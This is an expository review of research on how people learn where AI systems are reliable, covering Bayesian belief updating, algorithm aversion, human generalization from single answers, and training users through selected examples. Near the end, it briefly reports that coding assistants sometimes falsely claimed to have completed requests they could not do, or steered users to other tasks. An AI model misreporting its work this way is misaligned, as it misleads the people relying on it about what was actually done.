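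Other work gives reasons to expect a model's reliability to be uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in a prompt's wording, length or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one in ways that are hard to predict. The paper argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't find where it is reliable. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects examples, including larger models that do worse on certain tests and models whose accuracy falls when they spend more steps reasoning. It concludes that systematic study of jaggedness "remains at an early stage". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment with 577 participants, leaves the question of whether people can easily learn a jagged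 pattern to future research.

Language models add a source of randomness that Bansal and colleagues' list does not include. Their definition assumes that the AI always gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured this by having models attempt each question many times. It divided their errors into bias, a tendency to repeat the same mistake, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. The tests included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software. On questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance accounted for most of the error.

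Nobody can learn which attempts will fail by studying the question, because the question is the same each time. At best, a user can learn how often the model fails on that kind of question. For errors of this sort, asking again and comparing the answers may work better than remembering where the model goes wrong. Comparing answers would be less useful against bias, since the model would tend to repeat its mistake. A high share of variance means that a model's errors are less consistent, but not necessarily more frequent.

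Some failures that look random from outside may leave traces inside the model. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes two types of reasoning failure. In a committed failure, the model settles early on a wrong line of reasoning. In persistent uncertainty, it never settles on one, and its uncertainty keeps growing. The method tells them apart by measuring how uncertain the model is about each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Ordinary users don't see these measurements, but designers could turn them into a visible warning if they turn out to predict errors well.

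Even a simple pattern doesn't help people who don't notice the errors. Players in the assembly-line game were told after every round whether Marvin had been right, but *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports experiments in which people had to spot a model's errors themselves. In one, where the model was right only half the time, participants who caught more of its errors formed an accurate impression of its performance, while those who caught fewer overestimated it. Missed targets were consistently harder to spot than false alarms, and rare errors were harder to spot than common ones. *Navigating AI Errors* likewise treats error detection as something a human-AI team needs, along with an accurate understanding of how the system behaves.

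Greater accuracy can therefore make the remaining errors harder to learn. A player whose Marvin is right 80% of the time sees about 20 errors in 100 rounds. Someone using a model that is right 99% of the time would need about 2,000 answers to see 20 errors, and would have to notice each one.

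## How do beliefs about an AI's reliability change with experience?

The player who lost money on small circles worked out Marvin's weakness in stages. Her first loss was on a red circle, and she then made three wrong decisions about small blue circles before learning that Marvin failed on those too. Her later mistake on a red circle suggests she was still treating the two colors as separate problems.

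For most of that time her mental model was too narrow. Bansal and colleagues call such a model over-fitted, because it fits the observed failures too closely. They call a model that is too broad over-generalized. A hasty guess can be both too narrow and too broad. If she had decided after her first loss that Marvin fails on red objects, she would have overridden good advice about large red squares and still accepted bad advice about small blue circles.

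She could not have learned much from her first loss. Objects in her game had three visible features, so seven rules could explain a failure on a small red circle. Marvin might fail on anything red, anything small, any circle, any pair of those features, or only all three together. A failure on a small blue circle eliminates the four rules that mention red. If Marvin then gets a large circle and a small square right, only "small circles" remains. Four objects are enough in principle, but only for a player who remembers them all and knows that the errors follow a single rule without exceptions, which a real player doesn't know at the start.

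Players are also more likely to notice when their rule for overriding Marvin is too narrow than when it is too broad. If the rule is too narrow, they soon accept bad advice and lose again, but a player who always overrides Marvin on small squares may never check whether the advice was good.

### A benchmark for changing one's mind

Most studies of how people learn about an AI ask for something simpler than a rule about objects. They ask how often the AI is right. Researchers can compare the answers with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form for this problem, the rule is:

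posterior = (*S* *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p*₀ is the prior, the person's starting estimate of the chance that the AI will be right. *S* is the strength of that prior, measured as the number of past answers that would carry the same weight. The AI has since given *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, and the posterior is the estimate the person should now have.

Suppose a user starts with a prior of 80% and an *S* of 10, as if she had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. Her belief should fall to 73% (eight right out of 11) if the next answer is wrong, and rise to 82% (nine out of 11) if it is right. The table shows how much the result depends on *S*.

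| Strength of an 80% prior | After one wrong answer | After one right answer | After ten answers, three of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 2 | 53% | 87% | 38% |
| *S* = 10 | 73% | 82% | 55% |
| *S* = 50 | 78% | 80% | 72% |

The last column shows that a user can reason perfectly and still be far from the truth. If the AI's real accuracy is 30%, a user with an *S* of 10 should still estimate it at 55% after ten typical answers, because of her initial belief and how few answers she has seen.

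The formula assumes that the AI has the same chance of being right on every question and that this chance stays fixed. Marvin breaks the first assumption, so a player would need one count for small circles and another for everything else. An update to the AI can break the second, because the old counts describe the previous version.

### How far do people's beliefs move?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people with this benchmark. They had 240 American adults use an AI assistant whose answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all, and the order of the tasks varied. In each trial, the participant either answered or let the AI answer, then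 saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, and finally estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

To find each person's *S*, the researchers asked before each task what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and expects to drop to 73% after a wrong answer has an *S* of about 10.

Reported beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian formula requires, with a slope of 0.52 where 1 would be a full update. A strong prior can't easily explain the shortfall, because *S* came from people's own forecasts of how they would react. But some of those forecasts were incoherent, and the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the updates. Analyses with looser rules for including people gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

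Updating half as much as the formula prescribes can be expensive. In the hypothetical hospital, a review costs $100 and a wrong decision costs $1,000, so the doctor should review a patient whenever she thinks the classifier's chance of being right is below 90%. Suppose she starts at 95% for young patients with low blood pressure, with an *S* of 10, and then sees one error. The formula lowers her estimate to 86%, so she starts reviewing these patients. If she updates half as much, her estimate falls only to just under 91%, and she accepts the next recommendation without a review.

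Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, depending on the statistical model. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for these beliefs.

The researchers treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. People thought they were using the same assistant throughout, and an assistant that does badly at one task might well do badly at another. How far people should generalize from one kind of question to another depends on how strongly the AI's performance on the two is correlated, which participants had no way of knowing.

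People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often, while those who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy differed even before they saw any of its answers. These starting estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

### When the reported belief doesn't move

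An average step of one half could mean that everyone moves halfway, or that some people move fully and others don't move. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026) to find out which. The reported belief did not change after 67.3% of trials. The slope was 0.494 across all the trials they could compare with the benchmark, but 0.949, close to a full Bayesian step, across those where the report changed.

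Only about a third of reports changed, yet the overall slope was about a half, probably because reports changed more often after surprising answers, when the Bayesian update was larger.

The slope of 0.949 comes only from reports that changed. Leaving out the weakest reactions pushes the slope up, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. Biswas and colleagues present the figure as a description of the data and warn against reading it as a measure of learning.

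An unchanged report doesn't prove that a belief stayed the same, either. Take a user with an *S* of 10 who believes 80% after nine answers. A tenth right answer should raise her belief by 1 point, and a wrong one should lower it by 4. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she will report 80% in both cases. She may also repeat her last estimate because she is tired of the question. Participants gave a new estimate after each of 30 trials, along with ratings of their confidence and trust, and their reports changed most often in the first three trials of a task.

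Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation. Some participants never changed their reports during any of the three tasks. They started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else, with an average gap of about 30 points. By the end of a task, the others had narrowed the gap to 21 points, but theirs had not changed, even though they had seen equally surprising answers. If they had stopped using the slider, however, their real beliefs may have been more accurate than their reports. Their choices to use or refuse the AI could help settle this, but Biswas and colleagues leave a joint analysis of beliefs, reports and choices to future work.

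### First impressions and visible errors

In the formula, the final belief depends only on how many answers were right and how many were wrong, not on their order. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether order matters to people. Their 116 participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a name that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five pictures.

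The effect of seeing a system's errors first depended on expertise. Experts, who had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, trusted the system much less on average if they saw its errors first. Experts who saw right answers first began with high trust and adjusted it as errors appeared. Novices trusted the system more than the experts who saw errors first, regardless of the order they saw. Nourani and colleagues explain that novices relied on the system too much because they couldn't recognize its mistakes.

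The experts' lower average trust is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a perfect Bayesian's average trust over the session would also depend on the order of the answers. With an *S* of 10 and a prior of 80%, she would end at 54% in either order. But she would reach 93% after the 19 right answers if they came first, and would fall to 26% after the 21 wrong answers if those came first. A lasting bias would appear as a difference in trust at the end, after both groups had seen the same pictures. Nourani and colleagues conclude that early errors harmed experts' trust throughout the session, but a run of 21 errors is also far from ordinary use.

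Other research has found that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than human judgment, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) cites experiments by Mary Dzindolet, Berkeley Dietvorst and their colleagues that found this. It also cites work by Kun Yu and others, who found that a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

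Reacting more strongly to an AI's failures than to its successes can be rational. If a user believes the AI is right 80% of the time, a wrong answer surprises her more, so her Bayesian update after it should be four times as large as after a right answer. The evidence for a bias is that people give up an algorithm even when it would still have served them better than the alternative. Data from Biswas and colleagues also hint at a bias, since reports were somewhat more likely to change after the AI was wrong than after it was right, even when the two outcomes were equally surprising.

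People may also judge an AI's errors more harshly than those of other software. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers adjusted poor forecasts more when they came from an AI than from a traditional model with identical performance. Higher expectations could explain part of this, since a user who expects 90% reliability has more room to lower that estimate than one who expects 70%.

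Sharp losses of trust and the finding that people revise their estimates only half as far as they should can both be true, because the studies measured different things. A person might lower her estimate of an AI's accuracy by a few points and still stop using it, if the new estimate is below the accuracy she thinks she could achieve alone.

### What people are told and what they see

Users often hear how accurate an AI is before they try it. Yin and colleagues tested how long such a figure matters. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then switch. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 cases,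 they learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%, and then did another 20.

Before the feedback, people who had read a high accuracy figure for the model switched to its answer more often. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterward, when the effect was still statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 757 people, varied how accurate the model was on the first 20 cases. When it got all 20 right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 60%. When it got only 55% right, the difference was no longer significant. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model's score on the first 20 cases affected how much people relied on it afterward, whether they had read that it was 50% or 90% accurate. With this wider gap between the stated accuracies, the figure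 people had read also continued to affect their reliance, even after the model scored 55%.

People gave the stated figure surprisingly little weight compared with what the Bayesian formula recommends. The researchers had tested their models on 500 people. If a user treats 90% accuracy on 500 cases as a prior with an *S* of 500, a score of 11 out of 20 should lower her belief only to 89%. She would be right to lower it further if she suspected that her own cases differed from the test cases, which is common when a model goes into real use. But 20 cases are too few for a reliable estimate. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting 13 or fewer out of 20, which would make it look no better than 65% accurate. Yin and colleagues warn that people may come to distrust a good model after an unlucky start.

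Feedback also had an effect that the formula does not capture. In the first experiment, people in every group agreed with the model more after the feedback, including those who had expected 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done at least as well as the model in the first half. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own and relied on the model more when its score was higher. The one exception was a model advertised as 90% accurate that scored 55%. Even people who had scored lower than that did not rely on it significantly more.

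### Learning without feedback

In many jobs, nobody finds out whether the AI was right until much later, if at all. A college that rejects an applicant never learns how the applicant would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked what people use in place of this feedback and suspected that they use their own opinion.

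They gave 301 people the same speed dating task. The first 20 were cases that people in an earlier trial had felt confident about. Each participant worked with one of three models, all of which were right in 70% of these cases. One model agreed with the usual human answer 40% of the time, another 70% and the third 100%. For the last ten cases, all three models made the same predictions.

People relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often. Those in the 100% agreement group switched to the model's answer more often than those in the 40% group, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate, and they followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

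People can reasonably use how often a model agrees with them to judge its accuracy. If a person is right with probability *q*, a model is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). A person who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model in 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate model in only 56%. But a person who is guessing will agree with any model half the time, so they can't judge its accuracy this way.

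Judging a model by how often it agrees with them fails badly when people make the same mistakes as the model. Lu and Yin's first 20 cases included six that most people confidently got wrong. The model that always agreed with the majority got all six wrong too. People relied least on the model that agreed least often, although it was right about all six and could have helped them most. A doctor who judges a classifier this way will trust it when it repeats her mistakes and doubt it when it could correct them.

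In a second experiment, Lu and Yin gave 466 people limited feedback: the model's overall score on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Afterward, people relied more on the model with the higher score, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. An overall score doesn't show which answers were wrong, so it can correct people's general trust without helping them learn the error boundary.

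In a third experiment without feedback, disagreeing with the model on cases where people felt confident reduced their reliance on it, but only if they had also felt confident on the cases where they agreed with it. Lu and Yin suggest that when people feel confident, they treat a disagreement as an obvious mistake by the model. The analysis used only 308 of the 402 participants because the groups differed in how often they agreed with their models.

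### What happens over months of use?

These experiments all covered 100 answers or fewer. Evidence from longer use is scarce, and most of it concerns general trust. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics workers, including truck drivers, about their long-term work with an AI planning system. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), these experts came to trust the system over time although they knew it was imperfect. Their trust depended on its performance, consistency and transparency, and on their own values. Interviews about trust can't easily show whether they had learned which plans to check or had just become used to the errors.

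According to the same 2026 paper, AI support can improve people's results while making them worse at judging their own accuracy. Few studies have tracked this judgment over months. If people's judgment does decline, those who get no feedback will be less able to check the AI.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves. Users rated AI as more reliable over time, though their ratings stayed moderate. They also became more cautious about how safely AI systems handle data. The rise in perceived reliability might come from greater experience or from better models. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure the AI's accuracy on the users' own tasks in each wave and compare it with the users' beliefs.

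## How do people generalize from what they have seen an AI do?

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw an AI attempt the same kind of task many times. A player of the assembly-line game might see Marvin judge 20 small circles. Someone who uses a chatbot for emails, recipes, tax questions and code could ask it an unlimited number of questions, and she may ask many of them only once. She has to guess how it will do on a new question from its answers to other questions.

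In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), where *f* now stands for the model, *x*′ for a question it has already answered, and *b* for the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get a new question *x* right.

### Performance on the questions people choose

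A benchmark gives every model the same questions:

performance on a fixed test = Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is question *x*'s share of the test, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, partly according to what they think the model can do:

performance in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

The new term, *h*(*x* | *f*), is the share of people's questions to model *f* that are question *x*. A better model gets more answers right, but it may also change which questions people ask it.

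Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Someone who tries A may correctly conclude that it is good only for arithmetic. Someone who sees B solve multivariable problems may assume that it can do all three subjects. If each subject makes up a third of a test, and a third of the questions that B's user asks, B will fail a third of the questions in both cases.

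| | Correct subjects | Score on the test | What the user asks | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Arithmetic | 33% | Arithmetic only | 100% |
| Model B | Arithmetic, multivariable calculus | 67% | All three subjects | 67% |

B is at least as good as A on every question, but a third of the answers its user gets are wrong.

B's user also gets more right answers. With 30 questions in each subject, A's user gets 30 right answers, while B's user gets 60 right and 30 wrong. B is the worse choice only if a wrong answer costs more than a right one earns. With the assembly-line game's payoffs (4 cents for a right answer, minus 16 for a wrong one), A's user would earn 120 cents and B's would lose 240. If a wrong answer cost only 2 cents, B's user would earn 180.

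Vafa and colleagues prove that even if one model gets right everything a weaker model gets right, some choice of questions will make the stronger model do worse in use. The only exceptions are pairs in which one model is always right or always wrong. The proof does not show how often people choose questions that way.

### Which answers change people's beliefs?

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize by running a survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections of tests for language models and covered subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

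In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change people's estimates. That is often sensible, since a right answer about a television comedy is little evidence of whether a model can do arithmetic. But random pairs were therefore an inefficient way to study changes of belief, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. They used more of those pairs in each new stage of the survey. The 18,972 judgments they collected include many more changes of belief than random pairs would have produced.

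Given a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and a pair that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the model's answer was right did so about 60% of the time. People therefore seem to generalize in consistent ways that depend on what the questions are about. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change beliefs, compared with 32% for a right answer.

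### Do more capable models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's likely beliefs about eight models with the models' actual answers. They used BERT, rather than live users, to estimate what someone would believe after seeing one answer, and sampled 500 pairs of questions. A model scored well if the estimated confidence in it was high on questions it got right and low on questions it got wrong.

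The researchers repeated the scoring for users with different attitudes to risk. A user with a 50% threshold relies on a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so right and wrong answers count equally. For a user with a 99% threshold, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. The table shows three of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
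|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the lowest at 99%, where Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. In one of their examples, Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out a soccer player's final position after a series of swaps. People then expected it to solve an almost identical problem, but it got that one wrong.

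This is weaker evidence of a reversal than the calculus example might suggest. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, which could be chance with 500 pairs of questions. The score also barely reflects the fact that the better model makes fewer errors. At a 99% threshold, it depends almost entirely on the share of a model's wrong answers that people trust. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and its user trusts 36 of those answers, while a strong model gets 20 wrong and its user trusts 13. The weak model gets the better score because its user trusted 60% of its errors rather than 65%, even though that user accepted nearly three times as many wrong answers.

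The result therefore suggests that people may find it slightly harder to tell which questions a better model will get wrong. It does not show that they would be better off with Alpaca when mistakes have serious consequences. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't measure how well people's expectations fit current models.

### Do people expect one general ability?

People could also overestimate how similar an AI's abilities are to one another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 Mechanical Turk workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, each set on art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI. The researchers matched the human and AI partners on accuracy in each topic so that they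 could compare participants' beliefs about the two kinds of partner. Two-thirds of the participants learned both real scores after every set.

Without this feedback, people expected an AI partner to beat them by an average of 3 questions out of 12, and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. People who got feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

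Participants learned that their partners were better at some topics than others. But their estimates for an AI were much more closely correlated across topics than their estimates for a person. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. For example, people with a low-accuracy AI partner lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, although they had already underestimated the AI on mathematics and video games.

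People saw only four scores per topic, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to an AI partner's overall performance. But they had the same amount of evidence about human partners and distinguished more sharply between topics when judging them. An expectation that AI performs more evenly across topics might also help explain why beliefs about an assistant's accuracy carried over between unrelated tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

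The bias may be compatible with the finding that most answers change no beliefs, because Vafa and colleagues showed people a single answer, often on a very different subject, while the trivia players repeatedly saw whole scores. People may also see some abilities as closely related and others as separate. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that this is why an answer about mathematics changes expectations for physics but not for literature.

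### Easy mistakes and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge an AI by what humans find difficult, and they call this human projection. This reasoning works well for judging another person. Suppose a strong mathematics student fails 2% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% and 90%. A teacher initially thinks a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. The chance that he is weak rises to 91% if he fails an easy question, but only to 64% if he fails a hard one. Success on a hard question is likewise much better evidence of a strong student than success on an easy one.

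This reasoning goes wrong if different tasks are hard for an AI than for people. Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right and did about equally well on the questions people found easy and hard. But the 911 people who estimated its chances expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Another 222 people estimated a random human's chances, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

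Participants then saw the result of one question and revised their estimate for another. A success raised their estimate more if the question was hard, and a failure lowered it more if the question was easy. Judging by the study's regressions, the size of the revision differed between easy and hard questions by about 13 percentage points after a success, but only about 5 after a failure.

Human projection can also lead people to use an AI for everything or nothing. Someone who sees it beat humans on hard problems may conclude that it also beats them on easy ones. In a second experiment, 117 people assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. They then chose who should solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. Humans got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both.

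The best choice was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would produce an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would produce 13.2, and using humans for everything 10.1. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a humanlike logo, 34% of people chose it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% made the best choice.

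An earlier version of the experiment, with 309 people, also found that fewer people chose the black box for everything, but it did not find that more people made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems humans found hard, so the later version had clearer labels on the problems. The evidence that a less humanlike AI reduces overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

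Dreyfuss and Raux also studied real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is as useless as advice about the best baby food, but the first mistake is understandable and the second is much stranger. They showed 905 current and expecting parents one kind of mistake or the other. Of those who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively, went on to use it.

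The researchers see this as an overreaction, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. But two answers that are equally useless to the parent who asked can still be different evidence about how good the chatbot is. To show that the parents were wrong to react differently, the researchers would also need to show that strange mistakes are no more common in bad chatbots than in good ones.

### Is human difficulty a good guide?

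Models several generations newer than ChatGPT 3.5 still fail on some questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple prompts, many of them about pictures. Across 19 kinds of task, the models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. They almost always got logical deduction right, though it was the task people did worst on.

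The researchers wrote the prompts to make models fail, and they compared people and models on overlapping but different sets. The correlation on ordinary questions could be quite different.

An AI's success on one question may be a poor guide to how it will do on even a very similar one. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its prompts into families of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91% of single attempts right, but its chance of getting all four versions of a question right four times each was only 63%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, the figures were 98% and 92%. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had them in only one version.

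Some of these failures are systematic. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but rarely failed on the other three. A user could hardly have guessed this from the other versions. Some failures follow a pattern that people might learn. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either missed a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested earlier models on simplified versions of famous puzzles and found that making a problem easier did not necessarily help them.

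In some other areas, the problems people find hard are a better guide to where models fail. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems in abductive reasoning (finding the most plausible explanation for something). People solved 85% of the problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved, but 49% of those that at least three-quarters of the models failed. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found a weaker match between human and model difficulty on deliberately confusing computer code, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models and almost no match for models without reasoning training. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) argues that human and model difficulty differ more as models become more capable.

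Human projection may therefore work reasonably well for some kinds of problems and badly for others, so users who rely on it need to know which kind they are dealing with.

Greater accuracy may not make a model's failures easier to locate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with planks that sag more over longer gaps. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average gap is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 meters, which makes the bridge safer everywhere, but she still spends 80% of the distance on the longer gaps. A user who knew where the pylons were could ask only questions that fall in the short gaps. The comparison assumes that users' questions are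 spread evenly along the bridge. If developers add pylons where users ask the most questions, users will meet fewer long gaps than the comparison predicts.

A model's answers could help users learn what it can't do, but they sometimes hide its limits. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which people asked for something the model could not do. Sometimes the model refused or added a warning. Other times it steered the user to a different task, falsely claimed to have done what she asked, or tried without mentioning its limits. A refusal gives the user some evidence of what the model can't do, while a false claim of success gives her a misleading example to generalize from. The transcripts usually didn't show whether the user's beliefs had changed.

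### Do unexpected errors put people off?

If people judge an AI by human standards, they should be less willing to use one that fails on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex.

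Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool. If it drew the right diagram from their instructions, they earned 50 cents. The computer picked a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if their bid was at least as high. This gave them a reason to bid what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid fell only from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the examples, and had bid their expected earnings, their bids would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. The bids also depended on how well people thought they could write the instructions, which might explain why the bids started low and changed so little.

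Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who saw errors on hard ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161). Errors on easy diagrams did have a significantly worse effect on how useful people said they expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, they also seemed to lower bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, at least after five errors.

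These results conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux less than they seem to. In their mathematics experiment, the difficulty of a failed question shifted beliefs by only about 5 percentage points. With a 50-cent reward, that shift is worth 2.5 cents, but Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect differences of about 5 cents. Their diagrams may also have varied less in difficulty than the mathematics questions, since they ranged from three boxes to seven.

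Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, which separates alignment from clarity. Alignment is whether an AI's pattern of success and failure matches what people expect. Clarity is how certain people feel about what the AI can and can't do. A pattern that matches expectations is easier to learn, because a few examples are enough to confirm it. But people can also become certain about an unexpected pattern if it is obvious or they have enough experience with it.

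In the diagram experiment, a tool that failed on the simplest diagrams was surprising, but its errors were about as easy to notice as those of a tool that failed on the most complex ones. If people care mainly about clarity, they had little reason to bid differently for the two tools. People also don't need an AI to resemble a human to trust it. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know this and rely on it without hesitation.

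Anthis and colleagues propose testing the idea with errors that are harder to predict, either scattered at random or tied to something people might overlook, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect an unclear pattern to discourage people more than a surprising one.

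## Can selected examples teach people where an AI errs?

People who learn about an accurate AI only by using it may take a long time to see enough errors to find a pattern. A teacher who has the correct answers could go through a few informative cases with them before they start work. Researchers call this training onboarding.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for choosing the cases and teaching from them. The learner goes through four steps with each one:

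1. She answers the case herself or lets the AI answer it, as she would at work.
2. She sees the correct answer, the AI's answer, and whether she should have relied on the AI.
3. She sees two related cases for comparison and a description of what similar cases have in common.
4. She writes a rule about when to rely on the AI for cases like this.

### A model of the learner

An example is useful only if the learner applies its lesson to other cases. Mozannar and colleagues assume that she starts with a rule, such as accepting the AI's answer whenever she is unsure of her own. Each example then replaces that rule for similar cases, and the example's radius defines how similar they must be. Their model of the learner draws on research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar experiences.

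A new case may fall within the radius of several examples. They then vote, and the more similar examples count for more. Let *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) be the similarity between the new case *z* and example *zᵢ*, and let *rᵢ* be 1 if the example taught her to accept the AI's answer and 0 if it taught her to decide alone. Summing over the examples whose radius includes *z*, she accepts if

Σ *rᵢ* *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) / Σ *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) > ½

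If no example is similar enough, she uses her prior rule.

### Choosing the examples

To choose the examples, the designer needs past cases with known answers, the AI's result on each, and an estimate of how often the learner would get each one wrong. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each case, compare the learner's expected loss with the AI's, and record which of them is the better decider.
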